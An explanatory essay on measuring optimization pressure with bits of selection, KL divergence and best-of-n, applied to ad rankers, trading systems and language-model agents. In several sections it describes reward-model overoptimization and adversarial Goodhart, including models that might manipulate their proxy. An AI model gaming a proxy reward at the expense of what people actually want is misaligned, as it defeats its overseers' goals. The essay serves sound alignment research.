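# Can the optimization pressure of ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents be measured on one scale?

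## What is optimization pressure, and why compare it across systems?

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards a high score on its objective. A newspaper that tries two headlines and keeps the one with more clicks applies a little of it, and one that tries two million applies more. The phrase is common in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, because several arguments in the field depend on how much pressure is applied. According to these arguments, a system with an imperfect target does well enough under weak optimization and very badly under strong optimization, but the people who make them rarely quantify "strong".

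Ad rankers, trading systems and language-model agents all search through options for ones that score well. The score a system is built to raise is its proxy, and the true objective is what its owners or society want that score to stand for.

### Three systems that search

An ad ranker chooses which ad to show a person at a given moment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its system starts with tens of millions of ads. A retrieval stage named Andromeda cuts these to a few thousand, which larger models then rank. An auction picks the winner, which according to Instagram is the ad with the highest "total value score". This score combines the advertiser's bid, an estimate of how likely the person is to take the action the advertiser wants, and a rating of the ad's quality. Much of the proxy is therefore a prediction, and Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) lists click-through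 and conversion rates as what its central ads model predicts (a conversion is a purchase or other action the advertiser wants). Advertisers want customers and sales, and Instagram's stated aim is value for people as well as businesses. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports its results as clicks and conversions, with newer models raising conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. A conversion is close to what an advertiser wants, but it is a much weaker sign that the buyer was happy with the purchase.

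In its guidance on supervising trading algorithms, ESMA (2026), the European Union's financial-markets regulator, lists the choices an algorithm may make, including whether to place an order, when, at what price and in what quantity. Researchers also search for the strategy that governs these choices. They usually run candidate strategies on past prices, which is called backtesting, and compare their Sharpe ratios (average return divided by the volatility of returns). The backtested ratio is a proxy for the true objective, which is profit on future trades, and the two can differ widely. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) estimates that distinguishing a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from noise with 99.9% confidence requires 43 years of data.

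ESMA cares about more than the firm's profit. It reviewed firms' trading controls after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, and orderly markets are part of what society wants from trading systems.

A language-model agent is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, with tools that let it run code or browse the web. Its options are sequences of text and actions, far too many to list. Developers often train the underlying model to raise its score from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. That score is the proxy, and the true objective is work that people would approve of if they understood it fully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the gap between the two. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of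 human judges. They used its scores to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimized a language model against those proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Optimizing a proxy past the point where the true objective starts to fall is called overoptimization. The models were from the GPT-3 series and answered single prompts, so the result is more about the training method than about agents.

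The three kinds of system have begun to overlap. *What survives honest evaluation* (2026) examines a system that uses language models to drive its search for trading strategies and records every distinct strategy it evaluates.

### Counting against a baseline

Any measure of optimization needs a baseline, which is the probability distribution one would expect without the optimization, giving the probability of each possible outcome or action. In his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable an outcome at least as good as the actual one would be if nothing were optimizing.

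A baseline that picks one of 1,024 ads at random gives each ad a probability of 1 in 1,024. A ranker that always picks the ad with the highest score narrows those 1,024 possibilities to one, which takes ten halvings because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Each halving is one bit, so the choice amounts to 10 bits. If the 1,024 ads are random draws from a much larger pool, the figure is approximately 10 bits, because the best of them will on average sit in the top 1/1,025 of the pool. Researchers who work with natural logarithms count in nats instead. A nat is a narrowing by a factor of about 2.718, or 1.44 bits, so the same choice is 6.9 nats.

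The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the number of options adds only one bit, and choosing the best of a million options is worth about 20 bits. The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the 1,024 ads were shortlisted from a pool of 1,048,576, and the winner is the best in the whole pool. The choice is then worth 10 bits measured against the shortlist and 20 bits measured against the pool, and both figures are correct. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human problem-solving. A solution that seems obvious to a person hardly seems optimized, even though a chimpanzee might never find it, because the baseline already includes the person's own competence.

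### Goodhart's law

Ten bits of selection on a proxy need not be ten bits of selection on the true objective. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Sources disagree about the origin of that wording. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern in 1997, and Gao and colleagues credit Hoskin in 1996.

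*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that the law covers. In its basic model, a "regulator" (whoever does the optimizing) cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M. The regulator accepts only states in which M reaches a threshold, and raising the threshold increases the selection pressure.

**Regressional Goodhart** arises whenever the metric is the goal plus noise. Options with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have been lucky. If G and the noise Z are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected goal at a metric value of m is

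$$E[G \mid M=m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the goal and error components of a proxy have equal variances, an option that scores 3 on the proxy is worth only 1.5 on average, but more selection still helps. In trading, the proxy may have no goal component at all. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports 545 trials and calculates that, with 139 days of test data, the luckiest of that many independent strategies without skill should show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.26 per day, far above what any of its actual portfolios achieved.

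How mild this case is depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. The strong form is more likely when the distribution of these differences has a long tail, meaning that very large ones are more common.

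**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Gao and colleagues give an example for language models. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than is useful. They think this kind of failure is the main cause of the fall in their gold score. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise could not have caused the fall, because under that kind of noise the gold score never falls as the proxy score rises.

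**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention by the regulator, which breaks a relationship that may have been accurate until then. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that the windmills change the wind. Similarly, a large fund's orders can move the price that its strategy took as given.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with different goals. In a well-known story from French-colonial Hanoi, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Advertisers have a similar incentive to write whatever raises their score, and Instagram's quality score marks ads down for sensationalized language and engagement bait. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen and makes its own goal correlate with the metric's error. When the regulator selects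 on that metric, it also promotes the agent's goal, even if the agent selected only weakly.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the last category, "adversarial", is too broad to be of much use. It also raises a more tentative worry that the category is defined by who is involved, while at least the regressional and extremal kinds have statistical definitions. But that difference is useful for measurement. Regressional and extremal failures can occur without anyone gaming the proxy, since they require only selection pressure on it, so a count of that pressure has some chance of predicting them. The same count is a poor guide to what happens when an advertiser has worked out what the ranker rewards, because it leaves out the advertiser's own search. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiment to capture adversarial effects, since their models were too weak to manipulate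 the proxy, and they warn that their trends may break down once models can.

### Why a common scale

If optimizing a proxy strongly enough can cause a catastrophe without malice or gaming, it matters how much optimization is enough and whether deployed systems already apply that much. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at the proxy, and that AI therefore makes them more pressing. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines which models could be informative about an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law. It discusses an earlier formal argument by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic when resources are used optimally. That result doesn't establish what happens far short of the optimum, where every existing system presumably operates.

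Ad rankers and trading systems look like the obvious evidence, and people can read them in opposite ways.

On an optimistic reading, ad rankers and trading systems show that strong optimization is survivable. Meta's platforms process billions of user interactions a day, and ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception today. The proxies these systems optimize are crude, and everyone involved knows it. Failures such as flash crashes and clickbait have been local, and people have mostly contained them. The argument is that if heavy pressure on a bad proxy were enough to cause disaster, these industries should have come closer to one.

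On the pessimistic reading, the record is accurate but uninformative. A ranker can pick only from the ads in its pool, and an execution algorithm can choose only a few parameters of an order. Perhaps that is very little pressure, however much money and hardware the systems use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, often with little or no warning, and compares it to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them. Good behaviour under mild pressure would then be weak evidence about behaviour under strong pressure.

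Both sides can accept the same history. They disagree about how the pressure in today's systems compares with the pressure at which a proxy would fail catastrophically, but neither side has supplied a scale for comparing the two.

Four measures are candidates for a common scale. Bits of selection measure how rarely the baseline produces an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. KL divergence from a base policy measures how far optimization has moved a system's probabilities from those of the model or decision rule it started with. A best-of-n equivalent is the number of samples that would have to be drawn from the base policy for the highest-scoring one to match the system on some stated measure. Search compute is the computation used to find good options, either in training or when making a decision.

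These do not all measure the same thing. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes power, which shows in the effect on the world, from effort, which depends on how a particular searcher works. Compute measures effort, and a clumsy search can use a lot of it and achieve little. The other three are closer to measures of effect, but even they can give conflicting results. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward, with best-of-n sampling, using the same kind of model, the same task and the same proxy. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for comparable optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods.

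## How can optimization be counted in bits of selection?

Yudkowsky's method for counting bits of selection in *Measuring Optimization Power* requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. If there are finitely many outcomes, the weights can be equal.

To get the count, take the outcome the system achieved and add up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high, including the achieved outcome itself. Divide by the total weight to get a share, then take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. If the weights are baseline probabilities $p$, the total is 1 and the count for an outcome $x$ is

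$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$.

Suppose a ranker chooses from eight ads, the baseline shows each equally often, and the ranker shows the second best. Two of the eight ads are at least that good, so the share is a quarter and the count is 2 bits. Showing the best ad would count as 3 bits, the fifth best as 0.68 bits, and the worst as 0 bits, since every ad is at least as good as the worst.

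The worst outcome therefore scores zero on this scale, and random choice scores above zero on average. A ranker that picked among the eight ads at random would average 1.09 bits, and with a very long list the average rises to 1.44. This difference hardly matters for a system that scores 20 bits, but it matters a lot for one that scores 2.

The ordering also has to be independent of the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2^30, so anyone who sees the sequence first and then declares it the goal can claim 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that stating the goal and the strength of the optimizer takes some information, so the statement is worth making only if it shortens the description of what happens later by more than that.

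### Changing the list of outcomes

The number of bits depends on how one lists and weights the outcomes. In every row below, the ranker shows the same ad, the second best of the original eight.

| How the ads are listed or weighted | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ads with equal weights | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| The worst ad split into nine versions, each with equal weight | 2/16 | 3.00 |
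| The best ad split into seven versions, each with equal weight | 8/14 | 0.81 |
| The six worst ads merged into one entry, all entries with equal weight | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Eight ads, where the baseline shows one of the top two 3 times in 4 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| Eight ads, where the baseline shows one of the top two once in 1,024 times | 1/1,024 | 10.00 |

The splits and merges change the count only because each entry on the list gets the same weight. They don't change it if entries are weighted by probability, provided the nine versions of the worst ad share the probability that the single ad had. So the measure should use probabilities, but someone has to specify them, and the last two rows show how much the result depends on which are used.

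Giving every possible outcome equal weight can produce absurd scores, as a commenter points out under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. In the example, a list of outcomes includes "the laws of physics continue unbroken" and a great many ways for them to break, and the preference ordering ranks the unbroken laws first. If the list has a million entries, the laws of physics continuing to hold counts as about 20 bits of optimization.

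### Choosing the baseline

Yudkowsky's baseline leaves out all optimization. A summary from the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that hosts most of this discussion, leaves out only the process being measured. The summary was reposted in 2012 as *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power*. The two baselines can be very different. For a person on Instagram, the first might be an ad drawn at random from tens of millions, while the second would presumably be the ad last year's ranker would choose.

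Another example from the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is a robot that tidies a room. Its owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so a tidy room counts as 11 bits. For the same work, someone who gave "tidy" and "untidy" equal weight would count 1 bit, and someone who imagined 20 objects, each of which could lie in any of 100 places, with only one tidy arrangement, would count 133 bits.

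The baseline of what would have happened otherwise seems the most natural of these, but it can give a competent optimizer a score near zero. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan describes a competent player of the board game Go who is trying to win. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they falter, so removing the player would make their side more likely to win. Filan uses the example against a definition of optimization, but it also works against Yudkowsky's count. If Shin would have won 95% of such games, the player's win counts as 0.07 bits. Against a baseline of random moves that wins one game in a million, the same win counts as 20 bits. One commenter replies that if the player really wanted only for their side to win, keeping Shin out of the game was a mistake, and a low score is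 fair. That is a reasonable judgment of the player's contribution, but the score is a poor measure of how hard the player was searching. Ad rankers and trading systems are usually in the player's position, since another system would do much of the same job if they were switched off.

Critics in the same discussion make the more basic objection that probabilities describe someone's beliefs, and that it is odd for an optimizer's strength to depend on what an observer believes. One of them thinks that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Someone suggested in reply that a controlled experiment could replace beliefs, by recording what happens in the messy room with the robot and then in the same setup without it.

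An experiment can settle the question for small counts. A firm can leave some users on an old ranker and see how often it does as well as the new one. But 10,000 trials cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event, so an experiment of that size can measure about 13 bits at most. Anything higher requires a model of how the baseline behaves in cases too rare to observe. Yudkowsky expects exact figures to be impossible to get for the vast majority of real problems and offers the measure as an ideal to compare against. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the definition can't help anyone identify the pace of AI development.

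### Rarity and value

Even with an agreed baseline, the number of bits depends only on how the options rank. If the best of eight ads is worth $100, showing the second best counts as 2 bits whether it is worth $99 or $1.

Stuart Armstrong raised this objection in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. Commenters defended the measure, arguing that when extra bits add almost no value, the problem has little room for improvement and the optimizer isn't at fault. One imagined a problem whose solutions all have values between 0 and 1, with half of them at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get a solution in the top half, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

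The defence is sound, but the same number of bits can yield very different amounts of value in different problems, which matters for a danger threshold. If the values of the options follow a normal distribution, an option at the 10-bit level lies 3.1 standard deviations above the average and one at the 20-bit level lies 4.8 above it, so the extra ten bits add less than two standard deviations. Now suppose the values have a long tail, so that each doubling of value cuts the share of options at least that good to a quarter. An option at the 10-bit level is then worth 32 times the minimum, and one at the 20-bit level 1,024 times. Estimating what 20 bits can do to the world therefore also requires knowing the distribution of values.

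The count also doesn't measure how clever the search was. Another commenter compares subtraction with a notoriously hard problem, finding true-or-false values that give a logical formula a required result. One can set up both tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success. If the answer is a single 64-bit number, a program that finds it by subtraction scores 64 bits for one trivial calculation. The commenter concludes that a definition that rates a calculator as highly as a machine for solving such formulas is not very useful. This objection is less damaging to a measure of effect, since Yudkowsky never meant the count to measure effort.

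### Putting utilities into the measure

The obvious fix is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. But a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Multiplying all the utilities by 10 or adding 50 to each doesn't change any choice between actions, so it shouldn't change the amount of optimization either.

Some proposed measures fail because they depend on the unit in which value is expressed. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as a setting of a "Boltzmann optimizer", which moves probability towards higher-valued states as the power rises. At a power of 0, the starting distribution is unchanged. In an example with four states, the two best gain probability at a power of 1, but only the best does at a power of 10. The usual form of such an optimizer multiplies each state's starting probability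 by $e$ raised to the product of the optimizing power and the state's value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This accounts for how much better one state is than another. But a power of 10 with values in dollars is the same as a power of 0.1 with values in cents, so the number means little unless the unit is fixed. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find the same flaw in a proposal based on John Wentworth's work, in which each extra unit of expected utility (utility averaged over the possible results) counts as one extra bit.

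They also tried a version of Yudkowsky's formula that measures each utility from the worst outcome on the list. It counts, in bits, how small a fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result no longer depends on the units of utility, but it does depend on outcomes that can never happen. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Achieving the best scores 0.58 bits, because it supplies two thirds of the expected utility. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises the score to 1.58 bits. Such an addition moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original count and does not make it arbitrarily low, as the post claims. The measure is defective either way, because an impossible outcome should not affect it.

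Later in 2023 the two researchers listed six formal conditions they wanted a measure of optimization to satisfy. The measure would take as inputs a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function.

- **Continuity:** small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the measure.
- **Invariance under scaling:** multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
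- **Invariance under translation:** adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility:** an action scores zero if its expected utility equals the default's.
- **Strict monotonicity:** an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- **Convex-linearity:** if a weighted coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores with the same weights.

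The seventh condition was informal: the measure should be "interesting and not weird". Above all, it should reveal something that expected utility does not.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a measure meets the six formal conditions only if it is expected utility with a particular unit and zero. Convex-linearity requires an action's score to be an average of scores for the outcomes. Strict monotonicity requires these scores to order every gamble exactly as expected utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that order all gambles in the same way can differ only in their unit and zero. The zero condition sets the zero at the default's expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose.

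One measure divides the gain in expected utility over the default by the utility gap between two reference outcomes. A commenter on the authors' earlier post suggested another natural unit, the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. Both are usable, but neither is a count of bits. The authors call their result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet all seven conditions. They don't call it a proof, because a cleverly chosen unit might still be interesting.

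Yudkowsky's measure meets three of the six conditions: the two kinds of invariance and convex-linearity. It fails continuity because the count jumps when two outcomes become tied. If the third-best of eight ads improves until it equals the second best, the count for showing the second best drops from 2 bits to 1.42. The measure fails the zero condition because it is zero only when the worst outcome is certain.

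The failure of strict monotonicity is the most serious. The paper's counterexample has three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action delivers the middle outcome for certain, and the other is an even gamble between the worst and the best. The certain action is better, with an expected utility of 3 against the gamble's 2. But it scores only 0.58 bits, because two thirds of the baseline is at least as good as the middle outcome. The gamble scores 0 bits half of the time and 1.58 the other half, an average of 0.79.

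Choosing at random among the example's three outcomes, which involves no optimization, has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The gamble has a lower expected utility than that but the highest average number of bits, so counting bits ranks the three options in exactly the reverse order of their expected utility. When a system's results vary from one decision to the next, its average bits can therefore go up while its average result gets worse.

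### The least disturbance that would do as well

If the six conditions lead back to expected utility, a different measure must drop one of them. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity. It starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the default, whether the change is good or bad. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would reach an expected utility at least as high as the action did. An action that changes a great deal for a small gain therefore scores only as much as the small change that would have been enough.

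MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with KL divergence, an average log-ratio between two sets of probabilities. In the example with three outcomes, the certain action has an expected utility of 3. The smallest disturbance that matches it is 0.14 bits, which gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would raise the result back to the default's level. This gives the gamble a score of −0.02 bits and puts the three options in the right order.

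Without convex-linearity, an action's score can no longer be computed by assigning a number of bits to each outcome and averaging. Suppose there are two outcomes, each equally likely by default. An action that raises the chance of the better outcome to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, and doing nothing scores 0. If a fair coin decides between acting and doing nothing, the chance of the better outcome is 5/8 and the score is 0.05 bits, about half the average of the two scores. An engineer therefore could not score each ad shown and average those scores over a day, but would need to know the whole distribution of outcomes.

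The score also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The formula averages over the default distribution, so an action that guarantees the single best outcome scores infinity. If the formula averaged over the new distribution instead, guaranteeing the best of eight equally likely outcomes would score 3 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's count.

### Orderings or utilities?

Alex Altair, who has tried to build a general theory of optimization on Yudkowsky's definition, thinks the search for utilities was a mistake. In a comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he separates optimization from agency and says that optimization happens whenever the state of a system moves up an ordering. Natural selection does this by producing random mutations, some of which die out, without calculating how much better one organism is than another. An agent needs utilities because it has to choose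 between actions with uncertain results, such as a 30% chance of one state and a 70% chance of another. If Altair is right, most of the six conditions depend on utilities that optimization doesn't involve, so it matters much less that Yudkowsky's measure fails to meet them.

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair notes that some systems move up an ordering on their own, so he proposes "counterfactual optimization", which takes the bits a system gains and subtracts the average it would gain over the same period from a range of starting states. He would also reserve "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, as physicists use "power" for energy per unit of time. This would distinguish a system that gains 20 bits in a second from one that takes a year to do so.

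Mateusz Bagiński (2024) argues in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* that when results are uncertain, comparing optimizers requires numerical values as well as a ranking of states. In his example, one agent gets the best state half of the time and the third best the other half. Another gets the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. The ranking alone doesn't determine which agent optimizes more. Altair's formulas allow the ranking to be converted into bits and averaged, which, with eight equally likely states, gives 2.21 bits for the first agent and 1.99 for the second. But if the top four states are worth 100, 99, 10 and 0, the second agent does far better, with an average of 98 against 55. The bits act as a utility function, but one derived from the baseline instead of from what anyone values. Bagiński concludes that this casts doubt on the usefulness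 of a purely ordinal concept of optimization.

Which side is right depends on the decision a system makes. A ranker that always shows the ad with the highest score uses only the order of the scores. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms wouldn't change its choice as long as the order stayed the same, so a count based on ranking leaves out nothing that affected that choice. A trading system weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss also uses the sizes of the gain and loss. Two strategies can have the same count in bits even though one risks bankrupting the firm.

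## What do KL divergence and best-of-n measure?

Counting bits of selection requires a ranking of outcomes. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) requires only two sets of probabilities, and it measures how far an optimized policy has moved from its base policy. If the base policy $\pi_0$ chooses option $x$ with probability $\pi_0(x)$ and the optimized policy $\pi$ chooses it with probability $\pi(x)$, then

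$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

KL divergence adds up the logarithm of how many times more likely each option has become, weighted by how often the optimized policy chooses it. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

Suppose the base policy shows ads A and B equally often, and the optimized policy shows A 90% of the time. A has become 1.8 times as likely and B a fifth as likely, so the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, which is 0.37 nats or 0.53 bits. If the optimized policy always showed A, the divergence would be 0.69 nats, or one bit. If the base policy had shown A only 1% of the time and the optimized policy showed it 90% of the time, the divergence would be 3.8 nats.

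A policy that shows B 90% of the time is also 0.37 nats from the base policy, because KL divergence does not depend on which ad is better.

KL divergence and bits of selection agree exactly when a system keeps drawing from the base policy until an option meets a threshold. If a share $w$ of the base policy's options meet the threshold, each of them becomes $1/w$ times as likely and the rest become impossible, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/w)$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a method called rewind-and-repeat. A threshold that one option in 1,000 meets gives 6.91 nats, or 9.97 bits, and takes 1,000 draws on average to meet.

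### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n sampling fixes the number of draws instead of the threshold. It draws $n$ options from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If no two options can tie, its KL divergence from the base policy depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive this, replace each option's score with its percentile $u$, the share of the base policy's draws that score lower. If scores are continuous, the percentile of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The best of $n$ draws has a percentile below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Its probability density at $u$ is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, while the density for a single draw is 1. Putting these densities into the definition gives

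$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the second integral equals $-1/n$.

A rule that always landed in the top $1/n$ of options would have a KL divergence of $\ln n$. Best-of-n is less precise, so its KL divergence is lower. With 1,000 draws, the winner misses the top thousandth 37% of the time, and the KL divergence is almost one nat below $\ln 1000$.

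The formula is only an upper bound when there are finitely many possible outputs, which is always the case for a language model with a length limit. Beirami and colleagues proved this after researchers had treated the formula as exact for several years. In their simplest example, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. The best of $n$ draws is bad only if every draw is bad, so it is good with probability $1-2^{-n}$. The KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the good answer can at most double in probability. But the formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 draws and 5.9 for 1,000, and it keeps growing with $n$.

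The formula fails here because the draws repeat. Once the best possible output has appeared, further draws can't change the result. If no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 1,000 draws, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no output is more likely than one in 200 million. Long answers usually meet that condition easily, but short ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 draws.

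In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extended the bound beyond finite lists of outputs and showed when it is exact. The correction matters for any system that chooses from a short list. For example, the KL divergence from random choice of a ranker with 1,024 ads can never exceed 6.93 nats, however many times it samples.

### One search counted three ways

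The table below measures the same search in bits in three ways. The first column of figures is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, which is the number of bits for a threshold that one option in $n$ meets. The second is the KL divergence for continuous scores. The third is the average number of bits of selection under Yudkowsky's definition. If the winner is at percentile $u$, a share $1-u$ of the baseline is at least as good, so the search counts as $-\ln(1-u)$ nats. The average over many such searches is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ nats.

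| Draws | Log₂ n | KL divergence, in bits | Average bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 | 16.71 |

For 1,000 draws, the KL divergence is 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, and the average number of bits of selection is 10.8. The average is higher than log₂(1,000), or 9.97, because an unusually good winner raises the number of bits more than an unusually poor one lowers it. A winner in the top millionth has about ten bits more than 9.97, while one that only just makes the top hundredth has about three fewer.

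As $n$ grows, the gap between the last two columns settles at about 2.3 bits, so the choice of convention hardly matters for a large search. It matters a lot for a small search, since with two draws the average number of bits of selection is nearly eight times the KL divergence.

### How much a given amount can gain

Both $n$ and KL divergence limit how far a policy can raise its average score. Suppose that scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the best of $n$ draws exceeds the base policy's average by at most

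$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

on average, and a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ nats exceeds it by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The two proofs are nearly the same. Let $S$ be an option's score minus the base policy's average, and let $t$ be any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of $e^{tS}$ under the base policy is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The highest of $n$ values of $e^{tS}$ can't exceed their sum, so its average is at most $n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the average gain is at most $\ln n/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing this over $t$ gives the limit for best-of-n.

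*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a standard inequality to bound the gain at a given KL divergence. The average of $tS$ under any policy is at most that policy's KL divergence plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of $e^{tS}$. The gain is therefore at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is the same expression with $K$ in place of $\ln n$.

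For 1,000 draws, the limit based on $n$ is 3.72 standard deviations. Using best-of-n's KL divergence of 5.91 nats in the other limit gives a tighter 3.44, a refinement that Mroueh proves. The actual average gain is 3.24, which is close to the greatest gain possible for that KL divergence. A policy could reach 3.44 exactly by exponential tilting, the reweighting that a Boltzmann optimizer applies, with $S$ as the value and a suitable $t$ as the optimizing power.

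Because of the square roots, doubling the maximum gain requires four times the KL divergence. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on how scores are distributed under the base policy. It holds for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to $K$ itself.

The same limit applies to losses, and to the true objective as well as the proxy. If the true objective also has normal tails under the base policy, a policy at 10 nats can't be more than 4.5 standard deviations worse on average than the base policy. This condition is demanding because it excludes the case people worry about most, in which the base policy has a tiny chance of doing something enormously harmful.

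### The experiment that established the pattern

Most of the evidence on how KL divergence relates to true performance traces back to the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and held out a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The largest best-of-n run used 60,000 draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

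For each method, a simple curve fitted the rise and fall of the gold score well. The curves use the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as a measure of distance:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, $\alpha$ governs the early rise and $\beta$ the later decline. Each method has its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The early rise is proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the same form as the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

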